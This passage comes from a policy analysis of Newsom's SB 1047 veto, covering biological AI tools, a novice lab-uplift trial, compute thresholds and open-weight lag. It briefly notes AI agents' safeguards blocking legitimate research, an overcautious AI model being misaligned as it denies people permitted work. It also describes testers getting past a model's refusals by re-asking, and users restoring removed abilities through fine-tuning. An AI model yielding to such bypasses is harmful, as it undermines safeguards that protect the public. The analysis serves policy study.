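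The researchers and suppliers fixed the weakness at the synthesis companies, and federal policy has since focused there too. A White House policy of November 2026 requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that the policy puts the duties on suppliers and customers and "not necessarily" on developers of design tools. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require the suppliers themselves to screen. Analysts cited by NTI doubt that this would be enough if screeners keep looking for similarity to known sequences, since AI tools can design proteins with similar functions but different sequences.

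### Designing a pathogen

A toxin harms only the people exposed to it, whereas a pathogen can spread. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of the U.S. National Academies, uses this difference to sort the risks. The committee concluded that existing AI tools could design or redesign toxins, but that the resulting harm would probably stay local. The tools could also model a few features related to how severely an existing pathogen makes people ill, though scarce data and complex biology limited them. These specialized tools were weakest at designing new viruses, where success could kill the most people. None could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so.

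Later in 2025, researchers reported using AI to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The committee's unqualified statement about viruses is therefore dated, but bacteriophages do not infect people, and a virus dangerous to humans would have to enter human cells, survive the immune system and spread between people. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies a shortage of data on what sequences do, as opposed to data on the sequences themselves, as a current barrier to more capable models.

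Assessments from 2026 report steady improvement. NTI found that biological foundation models still struggled to predict the effects of mutations in viruses and to handle cases unlike their training data. Luhachack and colleagues, a team that includes National Academies staff, wrote in August that Evo 2's abilities alone do not mean that such models can now design dangerous new pathogens. They still regard building and testing a design as the bottleneck.

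RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives a more worrying picture. In earlier work with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, RAND rated 57 leading biological tools for their potential for misuse. It placed 13 in "Red", its category of high concern, and 15 in "Amber", which calls for a closer look, so about half raised some concern. It rated some tools Red because they could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. These ratings are compatible with the National Academies' findings, because a tool can perform one worrying step well without being able to design a whole pathogen. However, the ratings measure potential, and *Virologist Opinions*, a paper on governing AI in sensitive biological research, warns that relying only on theoretical potential may overestimate the risk.

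### Expert tools and novice users

Someone using a protein design model needs to know which protein to ask for, judge the output, and then make and test the protein in a laboratory. Few people have that training. A general model can explain a procedure to almost anyone, so it could make weapons work possible for many people who otherwise could not do it. Defenders of SB 1047 can therefore argue that large general models are more dangerous, even if specialized models are better at biology.

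Nobody knows the real numbers, but an invented example shows how a specialized model could be as dangerous as a general one. Suppose 100 people with the necessary training want to carry out an attack, and a specialized design tool raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. On average, the tool adds 0.1 successful attacks. If 10,000 untrained people also want to attack, and a general model raises each one's chance from zero to 1 in 100,000, that adds 0.1 as well. The specialized tool would be worse if it also let experts make each attack deadlier, and the general model would be worse if it helped novices a little more.

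*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on how much general models help novices with laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks without guidance. Together, the tasks resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

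Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure. That difference is well within what chance would produce. The group with models did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

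This result is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist, but it does not rule out that one could help substantially. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could do the work alone.

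The trial also leaves open how much newer models help, and how much models help users who are not novices. NTI discusses two other experiments. One was too small to settle the question for laboratory work, and the other found that language models helped substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. After releasing Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each judged that their model gave meaningful help to people with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help in developing new catastrophic weapons. General models may therefore make more people capable, mainly those who already have some training.

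Hong and colleagues did not compare general models with specialized design tools, so the trial cannot show which kind is more dangerous. Its findings about laboratory work apply to both. If a lack of physical skill stops most people who can question an expert chatbot, it should stop at least as many of those who have only a protein design program.

A dangerous specialized model is likely to have much less protection than a general model with the same abilities, which weakens the case for SB 1047's size thresholds. Epoch AI found documented safeguards on 95 percent of the frontier language models in its database but on only 1.4 percent of the other biological models. Developers have published the parameters, or weights, of about 23 percent of all the models, so anyone can run and modify them. Evo 2 and the open version of the protein model ESM3 were trained without certain viral and other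 pathogen-related sequences, but a user with the weights may be able to restore a missing ability by fine-tuning. Most biological models are probably too harmless to need safeguards, however, and Epoch AI did not test whether the existing safeguards work.

### General models that operate specialized tools

The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. A researcher can now describe a goal in plain English to an AI agent, a general model that can write code and run other software, and leave it to operate the biological tools. NTI reports that this has made computational biology more accessible, although the agents' safeguards often block legitimate work as well. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*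 (2026), the company withholds such research abilities from general users of its most capable model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a general model and a biological tool may together have abilities that neither shows when tested alone. Luhachack and colleagues similarly argue that the greatest change may come from connecting models to agents, data and automated laboratories. NTI describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through a remotely operated laboratory, but adds that such laboratories mostly automate fixed procedures and cannot do the range of work a human researcher does.

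SB 1047 would have covered part of this danger, because the risk assessment it required for a covered model could include whether the model might help an untrained person use a dangerous biological tool. The bill would not have covered cases where an expert used the tool directly, or where anyone used it through a general model below the thresholds.

Newsom was right that SB 1047 left out models that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons, and that their size is a poor guide to how much they could contribute. His claim that one of them may be as dangerous as the largest general models, or more so, has much less support. Specialized models outperform general ones at particular design tasks, but no published study shows one bringing anyone close to causing mass casualties, and each demonstration so far stopped well short of a weapon. Newsom wrote only that such models "may emerge",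 and new data could prove him right. The National Academies committee recommended watching for such data. For example, if researchers assemble good data linking viral sequences to how a disease spreads, it said the government should check whether models trained on that data could design new threats.

### A lower threshold for biology

A law that regulates by compute can still cover specialized models, as President Biden's executive order did by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Epoch AI found that xTrimoPGLM-100B was at about six times that threshold and that more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. Evo 2, which used about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, would have been at about 22 times the threshold. California could have adopted the same threshold if it had also waived the $100 million cost condition for biological models.

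The order applied the lower threshold only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which left a gap. Epoch AI calculated that a language model trained with 10^25 operations could train on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences without being covered by either threshold, because most of its data would be ordinary text. Galactica-120B, a scientific language model trained with over 10^23 operations on text and some biological data, probably fell outside the order for this reason. A rule could instead count the operations spent on biological data, or set a minimum amount of such data, though developers would then have to keep records of both.

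Even a well-drafted threshold for biological sequence data would cover only the largest biological models. It would not have applied to Urbina's software, however much compute it had used, because the software generated small drug-like molecules. As Heim and Koessler warned, a threshold low enough to cover most design tools would also cover a great many developers, and regulators still could not use it to identify which of their models was dangerous.

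## How soon do cheaper general models match the models the bill covered?

Compute was never a good guide to what specialized biological models can do. It works much better for general-purpose models, so they are a fairer test of Newsom's claim about "smaller" models. A general model trained with a thirtieth of SB 1047's compute threshold is normally much weaker than one trained above it, if developers build both at the same time with the same methods. As methods improve, models trained with less compute catch up. Recent estimates of how long this takes range from about three to ten months, depending on the year and the task.

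### Four ways ability comes apart from training compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Developers have removed duplicates from their training data, for example, and designed models that send each token through only some of their parts. Researchers usually measure this progress by how long it takes for the compute behind a given test score to halve. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, got 16 months for image recognition. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, got about eight months for language models, with a plausible range from five to fourteen. The time it takes for an ability to need k times less compute is then

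time = halving time × log₂ k

A thirtyfold saving takes about 4.9 halvings (log₂ 30). An ability that once took 10^26 operations would need a thirtieth of that after about two years if the requirement halves every five months, a little over three years if it halves every eight, and six and a half years if it halves every sixteen. Cheaper models have recently caught up faster than any of these rates would predict, so other factors must also be contributing.

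One of those is distillation, which means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning written out, and trains the student to produce similar text. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. The student skips much of the expensive work of finding good answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distillation as a way for developers to get comparable abilities while staying below a regulatory threshold. SB 1047 did not address this, because derivatives had to be copies of a covered model, and a student trained on a covered model's answers is not a copy. Since distillation needs a teacher, it explains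 how cheap models catch up with expensive ones much better than it explains how a cheap one could overtake them.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), pretraining used to take about 100 times more compute than everything after it. Around September 2024, the month of the veto, new techniques made the later stage far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, an older model cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new techniques, a model could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2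 million of further training. The older model would have been well above SB 1047's cost threshold, and the newer one would have cost less than a quarter of it. Epoch AI says the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate, based on limited data, and varies by benchmark.

A user can also get more out of a model by spending more computation each time it runs, which researchers call inference compute. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try the same problem many times. If a model succeeds on 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

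1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Making repeated attempts works best where a wrong answer is easy to recognize. Someone attacking a computer, for example, can run each attempt and see whether it works. The attempts take far less computation than a training run. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens, not counting the extra computation that long texts require. That is one ten-millionth of the bill's threshold for training.

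*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as models above it, but that the gains level off. A model of GPT-4's ability probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. The paper also considers counting inference compute toward the threshold and finds that the rule would then depend on how people use the model. Developers could not calculate that use before training, when SB 1047's first duties began.

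### Hooker's critique in 2024, and what came after

Most of this was already visible in July 2024, two months before the veto. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her evidence included a public leaderboard for open language models, where the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer had risen from about 39 to about 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

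These comparisons are weaker evidence against SB 1047 than they seem, because they measure model size in parameters, while the bill used training operations. Leaderboard scores can also rise because developers train models with the test in mind. Hooker's broader argument did not depend on the leaderboard. She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that a count of training operations leaves out everything a model gains from tools, searches and longer reasoning.

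Events have supported Hooker on most of this. The techniques that became widespread after September 2024 rely on training after pretraining and on longer reasoning in use, two of the gains she said the thresholds ignored. Developers also kept training very large models, as she expected they would for a while. She expected the next big gain in efficiency to require an entirely different architecture, but so far it has not. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its 2026 models on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since 2017, and made them cheaper by modifying it.

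Hooker proposed a threshold reset each year to a percentile of the models released, along with an index combining several measures of performance. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it could make Newsom's problem worse. If the threshold rises with the frontier, a model dangerous enough to regulate one year can fall below it the next without becoming any safer.

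### The arithmetic for open-weight models

DeepSeek became the standard example of a cheap model that competes with expensive ones. It releases open-weight models, meaning that it publishes the parameters for anyone to run and modify. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company describes a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

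6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

or about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. DeepSeek claimed performance comparable to leading closed models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The company put the training cost at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The arithmetic supports this figure, which many readers doubted because it was so low. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is roughly a third of the rated 16-bit speed of the H100, the chip on which Nvidia based the H800, and within the range Epoch AI considers normal for large runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently predicted similar totals from the model's design: 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million chip-hours.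 Its cost estimate was lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumed a lower price per operation.

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is far less than what it cost the company to be able to make V3. The figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and all the trial runs it used to choose the design, methods and data. The company's table also allows only 5,000 chip-hours for training after pretraining, which can hardly include the cost of building the R1-series model whose reasoning it distilled into V3.

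But that figure is close to the one SB 1047 would have used, since the bill counted only the cost of computing for the training run. By that measure, V3 cost one-eighteenth of the bill's threshold, and less than even the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. At the price DeepSeek assumed, about $1.70 for every 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $170 million.

The company's next generation was larger. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations for V4-Pro, just under a tenth of the threshold, and 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash. At V3's price per operation, V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million. To reach the threshold with V4-Pro's design, a developer would need

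10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 tokens

or 340 trillion, about ten times what DeepSeek used.

Hooker complained that the 2024 rules did not specify how to count a mixture of experts, and the choice matters for V4-Pro. Using all 1.6 trillion of its parameters in the formula would give about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. But most of those operations never took place, and SB 1047 counted the computing power a developer used, so the lower figure is the natural reading.

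Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table lists several of its estimates with the calculations for DeepSeek-V4.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute | Multiple of the threshold | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 | 126 |
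| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 0.33 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 5 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 0.66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 0.04 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 0.06 | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 0.10 | – |
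| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | open | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.02 | – |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Grok 4 less than seven months later, apparently with about a ninetieth of the compute. That is much faster than any estimate of algorithmic progress. The apparent gain may be partly due to xAI, Grok's developer, using its compute less efficiently than others, or to an error in Epoch AI's guess about an undisclosed figure. GPT-5 is a more informative comparison. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score in less than six months, with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI's margins of error for the two scores overlap widely, so the difference in ability could be larger than two points or zero. Even so, Kimi K2.5, at 6 percent of SB 1047's compute threshold, performed on these benchmarks much like the best models of the previous summer.

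### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The capability gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points, so open models were not clearly gaining ground. DeepSeek similarly estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the frontier. The company found that V4-Flash could match GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning when given more time, but it did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks.

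These measures track general ability, but SB 1047 was concerned with catastrophes. Of the critical harms the bill listed, cyberattacks are the best measured. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

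AISI first tested the models on 70 separate hacking problems, with five attempts at each. The problems ranged from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for specialists with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the second test, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was released. The range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

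The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-protected power company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned against drawing conclusions about any other ability. We can't infer the lag in biology from a four-month lag in hacking, because biology requires different knowledge and data.

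CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when Z.ai released it, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI had looked for the older closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, while CAISI compared it with the best ones available. A model can be only a few months behind and still much weaker after unusually large jumps like those AISI saw in April 2026 from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

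AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in Chrome, and suggested distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if closed developers block most requests for working attacks, because a model trained on their models' answers would then see few examples of such attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months on cyber tasks. It also describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A criminal could do serious harm with a working browser attack, but that is still far from causing half a billion dollars of damage to critical infrastructure.

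The lag between open and closed models only roughly shows how soon cheaper models match those SB 1047 covered, because the bill set its thresholds by compute and cost, and a developer can keep a cheap model closed or publish an expensive one. The open models with known compute all fall below the bill's thresholds, but Epoch AI's table gives no figure for GLM-5 or its successor GLM-5.1. Open weights also matter because anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and its developer cannot withdraw it once people have copies. AISI's testers met only occasional refusals from V4-Pro and got past them by asking again a few times.

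### Is the best model still an expensive one?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that dangerous abilities will still appear first in expensive models, even though cheap ones catch up later. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argued that the frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute". If so, a threshold helps regulators identify the developers most likely to encounter a new danger first.

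GPT-5 weakens that argument. OpenAI released it as its flagship in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Every earlier generation had used more than the one before. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model, where extra compute brought better returns, and competition left it little time to repeat the process on a model of GPT-4.5's size. OpenAI already had reason to doubt that size was enough. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

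Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Three times GPT-4's total is about 6.3 × 10^25 operations, well under SB 1047's threshold. If Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, the bill would not have covered GPT-5, the most capable model of August 2025, unless OpenAI had made it by fine-tuning a covered model. Newsom worried that the thresholds would miss small, specialized models, but by these estimates they might also have missed several leading general models, including some that their developers considered flagships.

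This is a strong argument against a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a weaker one against measuring compute at all, because the leading closed models in the table still used several times as much compute as the open models that later matched them. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5, and narrowly missed DeepSeek-V4-Pro. SB 1047's agency could have lowered the compute threshold to that level, but 10^25 operations cost about $17 million at DeepSeek's price, far below the bill's fixed cost threshold. The clause on similar performance, which Wiener deleted in June 2024, would have done more to cover cheaper models.

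Training runs may also have started growing again. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, because the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing so fast that it would soon be a large share of the total. After that, a developer cannot triple it without spending much more. Epoch AI was less sure there would be enough data and training problems to sustain the growth.

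### What a fixed threshold can do

More models cross a fixed compute threshold as developers buy more computing power, while the models below it become more capable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. That forecast dates from April 2025, before GPT-5 interrupted the growth in compute, so it may prove too high. The direction is still clear, and a fixed threshold can therefore burden more and more developers while missing more of the abilities it was meant to contain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted seven months before the veto that better hardware and software would weaken thresholds in this way.

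In return, the threshold gives people time to act before cheaper models catch up. If the first model that can guide a serious attack on a water system is a closed one above the threshold, its developer has to test for that ability before release, so the developer and the authorities learn of the danger while few people can use the model. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders can prepare, for instance by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. Tests of frontier models also show what cheaper models will probably be able to do next.

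Epoch AI, however, expects any ability that appears at the frontier to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. At AISI's estimated lag, a hacking ability that appeared in a closed model in February would reach an open one between June and September. SB 1047 required its agency to update the compute thresholds only once a year, so a few months' warning, though useful to security teams, would mostly be too short for the regulator. The new threshold might come months after the open model, and changing it then would not undo earlier downloads of the model's weights.

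A threshold can still be useful as a warning that cheaper models will soon match the covered ones. Heim and Koessler regard compute thresholds as one tool among several and say regulators need not choose between them and capability tests. But the warning helps only if someone acts on it. SB 1047 placed most of its duties on the developers of covered models and gave nobody the task of preparing for the cheaper models that would follow.

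Whether Newsom was right about smaller models therefore depends on whether one compares them with earlier expensive models or current ones. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Cheap general models regularly become as capable as the expensive ones of a year earlier, so if those earlier models were dangerous, the cheap ones will be too. The evidence is much weaker that a cheap general model would be "even more dangerous" than the best expensive models of its own time, because the open models have trailed in every one of these comparisons. SB 1047 would not have kept dangerous abilities under permanent control, but the public could reasonably have expected some warning, provided that the threshold was low enough to cover the leading models.

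## Did the bill put stringent rules on basic functions?

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the most basic functions whenever a large system performed them. Nearly all the bill's safety duties are in section 22603 of the enrolled text, and none of them sets a standard for a function such as answering customers or summarizing documents. They all fall on the developer of a covered model, and a business that only uses the model has none. But Newsom's objection had some merit, because the developer owed several of these duties regardless of what the model could do or how anyone used it.

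### Which duties grew with the risk

The California Legislature wrote some of the duties with words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", so they would have demanded more from the developer of a dangerous model than of a harmless one. Other duties were much the same for every covered model.

| What the developer had to do | When | Did the duty grow with the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | before training | yes, protections had to suit the model's risks |
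| Take measures against critical harm | before training, and again before use or release | yes, "reasonable care" |
| Make the model's actions traceable to it | before use or release | yes, "reasonable care" |
| Keep the model out of use if it posed an unreasonable risk | from first use onward | yes, affected only risky models |
| Report safety incidents | within 72 hours | yes, only incidents that raised the risk of critical harm |
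| Be able to shut the model down | before training | no |
| Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | before training | no, though the precautions in it could vary |
| Test for critical harm and keep records | before use or release | no, though the depth of testing could vary |
| Hire an outside auditor | yearly from 2026 | no |
| Send the Attorney General a signed statement | within 30 days of first use, then yearly | no |

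Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American negligence law, is the care that a prudent person would take in the circumstances. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that this standard weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit. He says the rule for nuclear power instead demands as much safety as operators can reasonably achieve, without weighing the two. A developer whose model could not plausibly help anyone cause a catastrophe would have needed few safeguards.

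The circumstances include how a developer makes its model available. A model that customers can reach only through a filtered interface poses less risk than one whose weights anyone can download, and the bill let developers take safeguards into account when they tested for risk. Newsom therefore overstated his point when he wrote that SB 1047 did not consider deployment. The bill had no test for whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, but deployment could affect the risk of critical harm and therefore how much care the developer owed. The bill also addressed one high-risk environment by requiring developers to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure.

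However, the bill listed factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how the developer's protocol compared with those for "comparably powerful models". Courts could therefore have compared a company that used its model only for modest purposes with companies whose uses were much riskier. The company could have argued that the comparison was unfair, since the listed factors were relevant but not conclusive.

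The fixed duties were mostly paperwork, but there was a lot of it. The safety protocol had nine required parts, and the developer had to describe six of them "in detail", including when it would order a shutdown and how its tests dealt with later modifications to the model. The developer also had to make senior staff responsible for following the protocol. The auditor had to examine those internal controls and the developer's compliance with the rest of the section. A developer with a harmless model could have put few precautions in its protocol, but it would still have had to write, publish and follow one, and pay for the audit.

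### A shop's chatbot

Customer service is a basic function, and the reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana used it to explain Newsom's objection in a news report that Mowshowitz quotes. A furniture shop, for example, might pay for access to a covered model and build a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and refunds.

The shop would have owed nothing under section 22603. It has not trained a covered model, so it is not a developer. That would remain true if it fine-tuned the model on its old customer emails. For 10 million tokens of email and a model with a trillion active parameters, the usual formula gives

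6 × 10^12 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^19 operations

which is one five-hundred-thousandth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold. At a dollar for every 10^18 operations, the price implied by the bill's main thresholds, it would cost about $60. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the bill's supporters, stresses that nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had a developer's duties.

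The developer that trained the model would have had to take reasonable care to stop its derivatives, including the chatbot, from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. In practice, it would have done most of this work before offering the model to anyone. The chatbot's main danger is that someone might persuade it to help with something harmful, such as an attack on a power grid. Safeguards in the underlying model would reduce that danger for all of the developer's customers at once.

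The developer would not have had to file a second first-use statement for the chatbot either. The bill required developers to submit a signed statement to the Attorney General within 30 days of first using a covered model or making it available, but it waived this requirement for a derivative if the developer had already filed a statement for the original model. A developer with 10,000 customers like the furniture shop would still have filed one first-use statement for the model, and then the yearly ones. The yearly audit covered the developer's own compliance, so new customers would not have led to more audits.

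Newsom's description of the bill is wrong for a business that builds a simple product on someone else's large model. If the business's chatbot promised a customer the wrong refund, SB 1047 would not have applied, because that mistake does not raise the risk of mass casualties or damage to infrastructure.

### A developer that uses its own model

Newsom's description fits better when the same company trains the model and uses it. For example, a large retailer might train a model above both thresholds and use it only to answer its customers' questions about refunds, without selling access to the model or publishing the weights.

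This retailer would have had every duty in the table. The bill's requirements applied before a developer used a covered model for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law, so they covered internal use as well as release. The bill made no exception for low-stakes tasks. The retailer would have had to publish a protocol and test whether its model could help cause a catastrophe before letting the model answer questions about refunds.

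Whether this would have been excessive depends on what the model could do. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, the duties make sense even though its present job is trivial, because a thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the retailer could soon start selling access. If the model had no such ability, protecting it against theft would still benefit the retailer, but an annual audit of its defenses against catastrophe would do very little for the public.

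Until June 2024, the bill would have let a developer in that position claim a limited duty exemption before training and avoid most of the requirements. Removing the exemption made Newsom's complaint stronger and the bill more burdensome for companies behind the frontier. Under the enrolled bill, a company that repeated in 2027 what its rivals had safely done in 2025 would have faced the same protocol, testing and audit requirements as they did, as long as its model was still above both thresholds.

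The retailer is an unlikely case, though, because a company has little reason to spend over $100 million training a model to discuss refunds when it can rent a good one for far less. The companies that train models this expensive mostly sell them for general use, and some of their customers will use them for trivial things. Those uses would have added almost nothing to a developer's duties, because the developer would already have had those duties for the model as a whole.

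### Did the bill restrict only release?

Mowshowitz replied to Newsom that SB 1047 did not restrict any functions. In his view, it governed only whether a model was safe to release, and after release "you're in the clear". He added that a law regulating AI by function would have to put rules on basic functions, which is what Newsom objected to.

The enrolled text supports the first part of this reply. The bill did not ban any task or require a license for one, and customers could put a released model to any lawful use without filing anything. It banned the use or release of a model only if the model posed an unreasonable risk. A customer-service bot and a medical assistant built on the same model would have had the same status under the bill.

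But the bill regulated more than release. Several duties began before training, when a developer might not yet have decided whether to release the model, and the retailer would have had to comply without releasing anything. After release, the developer would still have had to reassess its safeguards every year, undergo audits, file statements and report incidents, and keep copies of its protocol for five years after the model was no longer available. The ban on unreasonable risk would also have continued to apply. If researchers discovered a year after release that a model could guide a serious cyberattack, the developer would have had to address that risk to keep offering it.

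Mowshowitz knew this, since his guide to the bill covers each of the continuing duties. His phrase is accurate for a model's users, and for developers it is best read as a claim that they needed no further approval for each new use. That claim still answers Newsom's charge that the bill put standards on functions, but not the charge that developers had to meet standards regardless of function.

### What compliance would have cost

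How stringent those standards were depends partly on how much complying with SB 1047 would have cost, and nobody appears to have published an estimate. Most of the people who described the burden as heavy or light had a stake in the answer.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, campaigned against the bill. Its economic paper on SB 1047 (CalChamber 2024) cites Goldman Sachs analysts, who thought AI could eventually raise annual global output by 7 percent, and McKinsey, which valued generative AI at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. These estimates of what AI might be worth are relevant to the bill's cost only if one knows how much of that value the bill would have prevented. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber also predicted high compliance costs, arguing that the rules were vague, but the quoted passage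 gives no figure.

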